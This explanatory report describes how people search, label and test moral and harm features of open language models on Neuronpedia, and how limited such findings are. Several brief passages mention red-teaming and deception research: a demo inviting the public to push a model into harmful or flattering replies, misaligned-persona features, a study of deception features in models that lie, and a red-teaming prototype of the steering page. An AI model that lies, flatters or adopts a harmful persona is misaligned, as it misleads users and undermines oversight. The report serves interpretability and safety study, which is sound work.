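# How people explore moral and harm features on Neuronpedia, and how reliable their findings are

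## What is a moral feature on Neuronpedia?

Neuronpedia is a public website for examining the internal workings of open language models, whose parameters anyone can download. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023. By November 2026, its search covered more than 50 million internal components of models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and other developers. Many of these components are *features*, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that a second, smaller network has picked out. Features usually have a short description in English. A visitor can search the descriptions for "evil", "guilt" or "deception", open the page of any matching feature, try the feature on new text, or strengthen it and see what the model writes.

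A moral feature on Neuronpedia is a feature whose description uses moral vocabulary. The definition should claim no more than that, because nobody built the feature to be about morality and nothing in the model distinguishes it from the features for idioms or programming code. The description comes later, usually from another language model that has read some examples of text that activates the feature.

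### From tokens to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for that token. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters, has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes the result on, and this running vector is called the residual stream. Earlier layers affect later ones only through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far.

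The vector is hard to interpret one number at a time. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that single neurons are active for many unrelated ideas, although early researchers had hoped that each would stand for one. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives beginners a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis: models often need to represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons. They can share because any one piece of text involves only a few features. In Google DeepMind's example, a model draws on the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs for a text about omelettes, but it hardly draws on relativity for the omelettes.

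A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that takes advantage of this. Write h for the model's activity on one token at one layer. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns h into a long list of strengths, one for each feature:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activity from those strengths:

h ≈ f₁(h) d₁ + f₂(h) d₂ + … + f_M(h) d_M + b

Here fᵢ(h) is the strength of feature i on that token, and it is never negative. The vector dᵢ is the feature's direction, which is fixed and has as many entries as h, and b is a constant. The number of features, M, is much larger than the number of entries in h. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, σ is a "JumpReLU" function, which keeps a value if it exceeds the feature's own threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, meaning the feature is off.

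To train these SAEs, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, minimised the sum of two terms:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of features that are on)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activity. The squared error rewards an accurate copy, and the penalty, whose weight is λ, rewards doing it with few features. They also held every direction at length one, so that fᵢ(h) measures directly how much of a direction goes into the sum. In one of their SAEs for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, M is 16,384 and an average of 78 features are on for any token. The activity on a typical token is thus a sum of 78 directions and a constant, with the other 16,306 terms at zero.

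Training rewards a compact copy, regardless of what its parts mean. Researchers hope that these parts will match the concepts the model uses. Lieberum and colleagues call the units of an SAE *latents* to distinguish them from the concepts that a model is supposed to contain, and they leave open the question of whether SAEs find the "true" concepts at all. Neuronpedia's help page *SAE Features* makes a stronger claim, defining a feature as a "thing that the model knows".

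A larger SAE copies the model's activity more accurately at the same sparsity, and it captures some features that a smaller one misses completely. But a broad feature in a small SAE often breaks up into several narrower ones in a large SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. Whether a model appears to have one feature for evil or several may therefore depend on the size someone chose for the SAE before training it.

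### The hosted suites

Training SAEs is expensive, so most exploration relies on suites that a laboratory has already trained and released. Three of the suites on Neuronpedia are most relevant to this report.

| Suite | Developer | Released | Models | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | July 2024 | Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B (all layers) and 27B (three layers) | 16,384 to about 1 million |
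| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS team, Fudan University | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (all layers) | about 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B (all layers) | about 16,000 to 1 million |

M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. Gemma Scope alone contains more than 400 SAEs and 30 million features, although Google DeepMind expects many of the features to overlap.

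The suites differ in the kind of model their SAEs were trained on, which matters particularly for moral questions. Llama Scope and nearly all of Gemma Scope come from base models, which have learnt only to continue a text. The assistants that refuse requests or give advice are chat models, which have had further training. Lieberum and colleagues tested how well the older SAEs carry over by inserting them into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They raised the chat model's prediction error only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself did. This suggests that the older SAEs work well on most text, but they could still lack features that matter only in conversation, since those features might have little effect on the average error. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate chat version of every SAE on replies that the Gemma 3 models gave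 to prompts from public chat datasets. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lists jailbreaks and refusal among the behaviours that these chat versions should help researchers to study.

### Feature 3554, line by line

Feature 3554 of Gemma 2 2B is a fair example of what a search for "evil" can bring up. Its address on the site lists the model (Gemma-2-2B), the SAE (16-gemmascope-res-16k) and the index (3554), in the usual order. The address refers to the base model, the residual stream after layer 16, and the SAE with 16,384 features, of which an average of 78 are active at a time. The index is only the feature's position in the list, so feature 3555 may have nothing to do with morality.

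At the top of the page, Neuronpedia shows three labels written by different language models. GPT-4o mini wrote "terms related to moral judgments and concepts of good versus evil", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "associated with 'evil' or 'harm'", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "evil and its consequences". The labels share a subject but differ in how much they cover. If GPT-4o mini's label is right, the feature should also be active on talk of goodness, which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's label leaves out. "Harm" also covers injuries for which nobody is to blame. Visitors can test the labels by typing a sentence into a box on every feature page and seeing on which tokens the feature is active.

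The promoted words come next. These are the ten tokens whose scores the feature's direction raises most. The top token is "deeds" at 0.75, followed by "done" at 0.64, "done" without a space before it at 0.62, and "deed" at 0.60. A capitalised "Deeds" is further down at 0.56. These scores come from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that converts a model's final activity into a score for every possible next token, a technique called the logit lens. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) uses it to study SAE features in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.

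The five are words that come after "evil", as in "evil deeds" or "the evil done to them", rather than words for evil itself. The feature is most likely active on "evil" and similar words, and its direct effect is on which word comes next. The other five tokens are "rouille" (French for rust), "fulness", "migrationBuilder", "OMITBAD" and a fragment of Arabic. "Fulness" could be the end of "sinfulness", but "migrationBuilder" is a name from database code, and its score of 0.55 is just below that of "Deeds". So half of the list fits the labels, and most of the rest looks like noise.

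The page also lists ten tokens whose scores the direction lowers, including "getItemId", "UnsafeEnabled", "Cody" and a Persian form of "Wikipedia". None of them is a word for goodness, but this is only weak evidence against the direction running from good to evil, because Bloom and Lin found that the lowered tokens are often uninterpretable and that the two lists rarely both make sense.

The word "deeds" is not independent confirmation of two of the three labels. Both are Gemini labels, and Neuronpedia says the method behind them shows the labelling model the top ten promoted words along with stretches of text. The scores also give an incomplete account of what the feature does, because nine more layers operate on the activity between layer 16 and the output. A label based on statistics alone can be wrong, as Bloom and Lin found with feature 2896 in GPT-2 small. Their statistics suggested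 that it promotes boys' names over girls' names. When they looked closer, the feature did have to do with gender, but the most promoted tokens were not the common boys' names, and it seemed to be active mostly on punctuation after "he" or "his".

The activation density of feature 3554 is 0.241 per cent. The page's settings list 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 4,718,592 token positions, from an edition of the Pile, a large public collection of varied text. If the density was calculated from those prompts, the feature was active on about 11,400 tokens, or one in 415. It probably was, because PyPI's *SAEDashboard* describes software that generates data for Neuronpedia from a set number of prompts.

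With 78 of 16,384 features active at a time, the mean feature is active on about 0.48 per cent of tokens, twice as many as this one. But the mean is a poor guide to the typical feature, because it is raised by a cluster of features that Lieberum and colleagues found to be active extremely often. This feature is active on one token in 415, or about 2,400 in every million, which is surely far more than "evil" and its derivatives account for in general text. So it must also be active on many other tokens. These may be moral language in a wider sense, or tokens that have little to do with the labels and activate the feature only weakly. Density cannot show which, because it counts weak and strong activity equally, whereas the labels are based on the strongest examples.

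Densities also don't compare well between suites, because they depend on the text used to measure them. A feature for evil would presumably have a different density on sermons than on requests for help with a spreadsheet. One Gemma Scope 2 page on Neuronpedia lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens, from chat datasets. With that many tokens, a feature with a displayed density of 0.000 per cent could still be active on up to about 600 of them.

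Neuronpedia users can add features to lists, comment on them, vote on labels and write their own labels. In 2026, feature 3554 was in no list and had no comments, and everything on its page that assigns it a meaning came from a language model.

### Four claims from one page

A visitor to this page might come away with any of four claims:

1. Gemma 2 2B has a feature for evil.
2. The label "evil and its consequences" is accurate.
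3. The feature is active when the model itself does something harmful.
4. Changing the feature's strength changes how harmfully the model behaves.

People slide easily from one to the next, but each needs its own evidence, and the page supplies very uneven amounts of it.

The claim that a feature for evil exists is the easiest to support and the least informative. Gemma 2 2B alone has 425,984 features across its 16,384-feature residual-stream SAEs, one for each of its 26 layers, so a search for almost any common theme should find something. A match shows only that an SAE has a feature with a suitable label, which is weaker than saying that the model has a concept of evil and represents it in that feature. The phrase "the evil feature" is also misleading, because neighbouring layers and larger SAEs may well have their own.

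The label is accurate only if the feature is active on text about evil and its consequences, and mostly inactive on everything else. Examples of strong activity are only partial evidence of this, because they don't show how much text about evil the feature misses or what text activates it in the thousands of weaker cases.

The page gives no evidence about the model's own conduct. Its figures come from the Pile, which dates from 2020, four years before Gemma 2, so the model was reading this text and had written none of it. A label such as "deception" or "harm" doesn't distinguish between representing a topic and engaging in the behaviour. A feature with such a label can be active throughout a sermon against wickedness and, for all the page shows, inactive while the model writes plain instructions for a fraud.

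The claim that a feature changes behaviour is also separate, because a feature can reliably indicate something in the text and still have almost no influence on what the model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, taking 100 random features from each layer. They gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear among its top 20 promoted words. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature while the model processed the words "In my experience," and measured how far the highest-ranked promoted word rose in the model's predictions.

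Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. A feature at layer 8 that is active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Arad and colleagues saw no recognisable effect when they turned it up moderately, but when they turned it up a long way, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess when they turned up a feature for hair at layer 22, which had an output score of 0.81.

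Layer 16 is near the point where the later pattern begins, so depth alone can't tell us which kind of feature 3554 is. Its promoted words suggest a low input score, if it is active on "evil" and promotes "deeds". Measuring its output score would take a single run of the model. Even a high output score would show only that strengthening the feature makes "deeds" more likely as the next word, not that it makes the model do anything evil.

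## Who has searched and labelled these features?

Language models wrote every label on feature 3554, and no visitor had commented on it. In *Neuronpedia*, the first announcement of the project, Johnny Lin had instead described a game that would become "the Wikipedia for neurons", with players supplying the contents. Players wrote thousands of labels, but mostly for the neurons of an older model, and the game closed before the release of the suites in which people now look for evil or deception.

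### The game

Neuronpedia opened in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI. It included a game with a leaderboard, which required no technical knowledge. In "explain mode", players looked at the text on which a neuron was active and typed what they thought it responded to. In "dig mode", they checked the accuracy of explanations and earned "bones", a currency that bought hats for their character and its pet. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recalls that the hope was to use scored explanations to fine-tune models to explain neurons accurately.

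During the beta period, players submitted more than 3,000 explanations, and over half scored higher than GPT-4's. Players also cast over 500 votes and verified over 2,000 explanations. By the time the game closed, Lin had collected more than 10,000 explanations from users, about half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

That is a good result for a game aimed at the general public, but it depends on an automatic score that often did not reflect context. If a neuron was most active on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" would often score higher than the more precise "cat with a color before it". Dig mode let people check such cases, but Lin had not yet connected it to the scores when version 1.0 was ready.

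These totals count contributions, so they give little idea of how many people took part. A hundred players writing a hundred explanations each could have produced 10,000. The beta also had only about one vote for every six explanations, too few to determine which of several explanations was best.

The game covered little of what Neuronpedia now holds. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 neurons of the kind the players were explaining, so 10,000 explanations would cover little more than a quarter of them, even with no duplicates. The researchers Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aiden Ewart also supplied the players with some features from early SAEs. Only about 3,000 of those features were ever active, around 800 of them only weakly.

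### The turn to researchers

Lin closed the game in early 2024 because, by Lin's account, it served only one part of one research question. Neuronpedia would instead host other people's SAEs, with a page for every feature. Lin credits this new direction to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 small. Lin and Bloom compared the plan to shared genetics databases, which many laboratories use and add to.

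From the start, the new site's team had GPT-3.5 Turbo label the features in Bloom's SAEs, and planned to look into doing the same for new SAEs as researchers uploaded them. In March 2024, Neuronpedia also opened an API, which let researchers retrieve or test features from their own code. Neuronpedia calls it the first of its kind for interpretability.

The change also gave the project steadier funding. A three-month grant from an effective altruism fund had supported the game, and Lin had used personal savings to help pay for the servers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from advanced technology, then funded the project for a year. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Decode Research builds and operates the site, with Lin as its primary contributor, and has no plans to make money from it. By November 2026, Neuronpedia listed Open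 Philanthropy, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters. Anthropic's researchers had also produced several of the site's most prominently featured releases.

Lin released Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, along with more than four terabytes of data on 11 models. Anyone can run a copy of the site, publicly or privately, and load their own SAEs into it. Lin says the team also experimented with changing the steering page slightly to make a prototype for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses). Lin thought the prototype could easily have been extended to deception and violence. The idea came from the people who run the site, as did much else on it that concerns harm.

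### Who writes the labels now

The March 2025 release contained more than 50 million explanations. The game had supplied a little over 10,000, or about one in 5,000. Users can still write labels by hand, so the human share could be somewhat larger, but reaching one per cent would take about half a million human-written labels.

The labels on Gemma Scope and Llama Scope features also can't have come from the game, because it closed months before either suite came out. A language model wrote every moral label in the two suites, except any that people have since added by hand.

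On a Llama Scope page for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia credits a label to GPT-4o mini with the note "Triggered by @bot". The @bot account is presumably the site's own labelling program. Three other Llama Scope pages, from layers 4, 8 and 15, have the same credit, and so does the page for a feature of Pythia-70M, a small research model. None of the five labels concerns morality, and some are too broad to help much in a search, such as "proper nouns and specific entities" for the layer 4 feature.

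The label at layer 15 also has the note "No Scores", as does the one for Pythia, so visitors to these two pages get no measure of the labels' accuracy. Players in the game, by contrast, competed to write the label with the highest score.

A Neuronpedia visitor who dislikes a label can choose a language model from a menu and have it generate another, which then appears with the visitor's username beside it. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash had labelled feature 130116 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, "Names and suggestions". A named user then had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, generate a second label, which described the words an assistant uses to introduce a list, such as "Here are some suggestions". Neuronpedia displays both labels. The same user had o4-mini label feature 130263, which it linked to camera lenses. The user chose the features, and perhaps the model, but o4-mini wrote the text,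 so a username beside a label is not evidence that a person read the examples and came to a view.

Both the @bot labels and these o4-mini labels come from OpenAI's method, which Lin adapted for newer models, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*. Neuronpedia has since developed its own method, described in *np_acts-logits-general*, which gives the labelling model fewer instructions and relies more on the model's intelligence. It shows the model only 24 tokens around each point of strongest activity, which may often be too few to tell whether somebody is lying or writing about lies.

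Labels can also change in bulk. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's developers announced in a blog post, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, that they had refreshed many Gemma Scope labels with a new method designed for models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The refresh covered parts of the suites for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including the SAE that contains feature 3554. The SAEs it covered hold about 1.6 million features in total, but the developers did not relabel every feature. A search for "guilt" could therefore return different features before and after the refresh, even though the model and the SAE stayed the same.

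### The 1.3 million "community explanations"

On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia announced "8.6M Neurons for 9 Models, 1.3M Community Explanations, and ICA Lens" on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. If people had written all 1.3 million explanations, they would have done about 130 times as much labelling as the game's players.

The announcement's subtitle doesn't identify the writers, and Neuronpedia uses "community" loosely. Its home page gives the "Community" badge to both ICA Lens, which comes from outside researchers, and "MLP Neurons", a collection whose listed author is Neuronpedia itself. MLP neurons are the individual units inside a model's layers, the kind that the game's players explained in GPT-2 small.

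*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses human labelling, but on a much smaller scale. It finds directions in a model's activity without training an SAE, by searching for those along which the values depart most from a bell curve. Annotators first read the examples that activate a direction most strongly. They then test the label by writing new sentences that should activate the direction if the label is right, and matched sentences that should not, and revise the label if the results are weak. This process is more careful than anything the feature pages require, but it would be far too slow for 1.3 million labels. Liu and Han list automatic annotation as a possible future project.

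At one minute per label, 1.3 million labels would take one person about 21,700 hours, or nearly 11 years of full-time work. Language models almost certainly wrote most of them, so the number is not evidence of a large group of human readers. People outside the Neuronpedia team may have run those models and contributed the results. The number also concerns neurons at least as much as the SAE features that appear in searches for moral words.

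### How people share what they find

Visitors can add features to lists, comment on them, and link to a feature page or embed it in another website. They can also share a link to a search or a steered conversation. Nobody else can browse these searches and conversations until the visitor shares them, according to Neuronpedia's privacy policy, and the site doesn't save one-off tests of a feature. Thousands of people could have searched for "evil" without leaving a public trace, so those who have published something may be a small share of those who have looked.

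The best-documented cases involving harm began with researchers. Andy Arditi and a colleague named Chen searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct for "misaligned persona" features, which are associated with a model taking on a harmful character. They described the work on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Neuronpedia hosts their SAEs for seven layers of each model, with automatic labels and some examples of steering in Llama, so readers of the post can open the features and try to reproduce the effect.

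The title of the misaligned-persona release can mislead someone who arrives through a search. The release covers entire SAEs, so a feature's presence in it is no sign that the feature relates to misalignment. The SAE for layer 11 of Llama, for example, has 131,072 features, including the two about lists and camera lenses.

In January 2026, Neuronpedia and Anthropic invited the public to test a demonstration that compares the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a version whose internal activity is limited to keep it close to its usual character as an assistant. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, asked readers to try to push the limited version into harmful or flattering replies and to share their conversations. This is the closest thing to a crowd exercise since the game, but participants test a single direction that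 researchers had already chosen rather than search for new features. Chanin and colleagues also link to a demonstration of safety-relevant features in Gemma Scope 2, which gives newcomers a selection to start from.

Other people have worked on harm features more independently. One wrote a post about murder intent in Gemma 3, and volunteers contributed to Secret Agenda, a study of deception features in models that lie.

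The wider community's most visible contribution is software. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces a public Neuronpedia directory of interpretability tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. The post also presents a tool by Melissa Wessel that shows two feature pages side by side. A user could, for example, compare a feature from the base version of Gemma 3 4B with one from the chat version, to help find out whether a moral feature changes when a model is trained to be an assistant.

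While studying interpretability through ARENA, a training programme for people who want to do AI safety research, Zach Goldfine built a program that helps coding agents repeat published studies on other models. Lin and colleagues report that Goldfine used it for a draft replication, in six open models, of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts. The project did not add labels to feature pages. In July 2026, Neuronpedia again asked its readers for technical contributions, this time for a tool called the Jacobian lens, which has to be fitted to each model separately.

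### How much discussion the pages carry

Like feature 3554, feature 130116 had no comments and was in no list on Neuronpedia. Only feature 3554 has a moral label, and two pages are too few to show how common discussion is. Even if half of all pages had comments, two pages picked at random would both have none a quarter of the time.

The number of pages is stronger evidence that most features have not been discussed. For Gemma 3 alone, Chanin and colleagues count more than 64 million features and similar units. If a thousand people each commented on a hundred different ones, more than 99.8 per cent would still have no comment. Discussion probably gathers around the few features mentioned in a paper, post or demonstration. A moral feature found through search will usually have no discussion, so the lack of objections to its label doesn't show that anyone has checked it.

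## How does a search for a moral concept work, and what does it miss?

Visitors can search Neuronpedia for a moral concept in two ways. A label search compares their query with the stored labels. A text search runs a text through the model and lists the features that are active on it. The two can return quite different results, because the label search doesn't use the model and the text search doesn't use labels to rank features.

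### Searching the labels

A label search ranks features by how close their labels are in meaning to the query. Software for this usually turns every label into a vector, known as an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the query and computes the cosine similarity of the query q and each label l:

cos(q, l) = (q · l) / (‖q‖ ‖l‖)

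The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The labels with the highest values come first, so a search for "harm" can return a feature labelled "injuries and damage" even though the label doesn't contain the word "harm".

Searching for a concept is the quickest way to look through millions of features, but the results depend entirely on the labels. If a feature is active on descriptions of cruelty but its label is "dramatic scenes in fiction", a search for "cruelty" will probably miss it. A search for "harm" will return a feature labeled "harm" whether or not the label is right.

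### Searching with a text

For a text search, Neuronpedia splits the text into tokens, runs the model and applies the encoder of each SAE in the chosen set. It ranks features by their highest activity on any token. A user can restrict the search to certain layers, or select some of the tokens and sort features by their total activity on them. Neuronpedia demonstrates token selection in GPT-2 small with a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the user selects the title, the top result is a feature that is active on "Great" and may have little to do with the novel.

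*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a version of search that shows the top features for each token separately. By default, it ranks features by the number of tokens on which they are active. It searches only one SAE at a time, so covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B takes 26 searches.

Even a short text activates many features. In the SAE that contains feature 3554, a sentence of 20 tokens produces about 1,560 activations, at 78 per token. Many of these will concern grammar, style or the general subject. A slider hides features whose density is above a chosen limit, but it can also hide the feature the visitor is looking for. A feature for harm in general, for example, should be active on more text than a feature for poison. Lin raised the limit for this reason when searching for a feature for words that start with "z".

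A text search can find features even when their labels are wrong or missing. But the visitor has to think of a suitable text and then work out what in it activated each feature. "He put poison in her tea" might bring up features for poison, tea, the past tense and the word "her". Excluding features that also activate on "He put sugar in her tea" would remove many of these, but a feature for toxic chemicals would remain alongside any feature for harm.

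### Four features for harm and morality

Searches for "harm" and "morality" can lead to features as different as these four:

| Model and layer | Feature | Label (shortened in the second row) | Density | First four promoted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 3989 | references to the word "harm" | 0.012% | onics, ony, harm, onic |
| Gemma 2B, layer 6 | 5753 | significant mentions of the concept of "harm" | 0.522% | ecru, desir, eiffel, panama |
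| Gemma 2B, layer 10 | 6730 | concepts related to morality and what is considered "right." | 0.097% | bandung, Minang, maroc, ristor |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 2 | 6410 | discussions or references to moral values and ethical considerations | 0.054% | moral, Moral, TagMode, BindingResult |

Gemma 2B is a first-generation Gemma model and is different from Gemma 2 2B. Joseph Bloom released the SAEs for the first three features, and the fourth comes from Gemma Scope.

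The GPT-2 feature seems to represent the string of letters "harm". According to Neuronpedia, it promotes word endings that complete "harmonics", "harmony", "harmonic", "harmonica" and "harmonies", none of which relates to injury. The SAE also reads the residual stream as it enters layer 1, when only layer 0 has processed the text, which leaves little computation for working out what a whole sentence describes. The label in the table is fair because it mentions only the word. GPT-4o mini's label for the same feature, "terms related to harm and its variations", could more easily mislead someone looking for the idea of harm.

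The layer 6 feature in Gemma 2B is more than 40 times as dense. It is active on about one token in 190, far more often than the word "harm" could occur in ordinary web text. Either it covers a very wide range of events or its label fits only some of its activity. The promoted words on its Neuronpedia page don't show which, because they include "stockholm", "milano" and "swarovski". The layer 10 feature has a similar list, with the Indonesian city of Bandung, the French name for Morocco and "megane", a Renault car. Since the two features have different labels, this odd mixture of names probably reflects a quirk of the model or its SAEs rather than anything about harm or morality.

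The layer 10 label is also ambiguous. It puts "right" in quotation marks, so the feature could be active on the word in "the right thing to do", but also in "right now" or "turn right".

Four of the ten promoted tokens on the Gemma 2 2B feature's page are variants of "moral", with or without a capital letter or a preceding space. This suggests an early-layer feature for the word. If so, it may be active on "the moral of the story" but inactive on an argument about whether to keep a promise, where a visitor who read the label would expect it to be active.

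All four pages showed "No Known Activations" where example texts normally appear. None had a comment or belonged to a list. A visitor therefore has to test these features with new text to find out what they respond to.

### A word or an idea?

The test box on each feature page is well suited to this question. The texts should separate the word from the idea, as in this small set for "harm":

| Test text | A feature for the word | A feature for the idea |
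|---|---|---|
| The new rule will harm small farms. | active | active |
| She played the harmonica. | perhaps active | inactive |
| The fall broke two of her ribs. | inactive | active |
| El humo daña los pulmones. (Smoke damages the lungs.) | inactive | active |
| He held the pillow over her face until she stopped moving. | inactive | active |
| He put the pillow under her head and she fell asleep. | inactive | inactive |

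The harmonica sentence is informative only if the model splits the word so that "harm" is its own token. In the first pillow sentence, the feature may become active only near the end, once it is clear what is happening, so the visitor should check every token. A feature that is active on English descriptions of injury but not on the Spanish sentence could still represent an idea, since the model may have a separate feature for Spanish.

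*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents run tests of this kind. The agents searched for 17 concepts in SAEs with 131,072 features each, from layers 9 and 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Claude Opus 5 found a candidate feature for "cat" whose activity was 32.92 on a sentence about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.54. The agent concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and chose a different one that responded to the animal.

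Good test texts don't help if the tester misreads the results. In a search for Portuguese text, the same agent wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for reports of clinical symptoms even though its activity was 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms in it. The feature seems to have responded to the format of the document. A supposed harm feature could also be responding to the style of crime reports, so the controls should include crime reports in which nobody gets hurt.

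A single token can also distort the comparison. In one control text, a borrowed Portuguese word spiked to 5.56, while activity across a full Portuguese sentence stayed around 2.96. Tan and colleagues therefore averaged the activity of each text's three most active tokens. In a search for "harm", this would reduce the weight of one striking word, such as "knife" in a text about cooking.

### Why one idea can have several features, or none

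Even careful testing may not find a single feature that covers all harm. One reason is that the SAE may have divided harm among several narrower features, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split wherever an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03.

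F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the tokens picked out that really start with the letter, and recall is the share of all tokens starting with the letter that are picked out:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Splitting a concept across several features matters little if a visitor finds all of them. A search might return separate features for physical injury, financial loss and insults, and together they could cover harm quite well.

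Feature absorption is harder to notice because it leaves unexpected gaps in a feature that otherwise looks right. It occurs when one concept always implies another, as poisoning implies harm. Suppose the model's activity on a passage about poisoning contains a direction p for harm in general and a direction c for poisoning. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features to reproduce p + c. But if the poisoning feature has the direction of p + c, it can reproduce the sum alone, and the general harm feature can be off. This is equally accurate and uses one active feature instead of two, which training rewards.

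Chanin and colleagues first showed this with artificial data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside a more common one. The SAE learnt to turn off the common feature whenever the rarer one was present, and mixed the common feature's direction into the rarer one's.

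They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a feature for words that start with "s" and has an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Feature 1085 is active on "short" and its variants instead. It points in the "starts with s" direction only about a fifth as much as feature 6510 does, but it is about five times as active. Turning off feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with s" component from feature 1085's direction, turning the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

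Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It can mislead a visitor even when the labels are correct. If it affects moral concepts in the same way, a general harm feature could be active on most accounts of harm but inactive on poisoning or arson, because those have their own features. The feature's failure to activate on one harmful scene would then show a gap in what it covers, but not that it represents only a word.

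Some newer SAEs may reduce the problem. Lin tested a "Matryoshka" SAE for Gemma 2 2B. This type of SAE learns to reconstruct the model's activity from nested subsets of its features, from small to large. A feature for words that start with "z" was active on all 427 such words in an English Scrabble list. The test included only z-words, so it measured recall but not precision.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features miss relevant texts, without choosing a concept in advance. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share that also activated the feature. Their motivating example is a feature for harmful requests, which would be much less useful if it activated on only some of them.

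Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high scores for interpretability, 82 (about 6 per cent) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (about 2 per cent) on a fifth or fewer. These low percentages describe a favourable selection, because the researchers had already excluded rare features and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 79 per cent of the features sampled. Human judges rated 79 per cent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of real examples, so poor texts do not explain the failures. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider, so a larger SAE may offer more harm features, but they may be inactive on more of the relevant texts.

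### The effect of the random start

The features also depend on chance. Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which are set by a value called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the output of one layer's feedforward network in Pythia 160M, a small research model. An algorithm then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

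Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the others. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30 per cent. Many of the unshared features were quite interpretable, so a sensible label doesn't guarantee that a feature would appear again with another seed. A concept with no feature in one SAE might also have had one if the SAE had been trained with a different seed.

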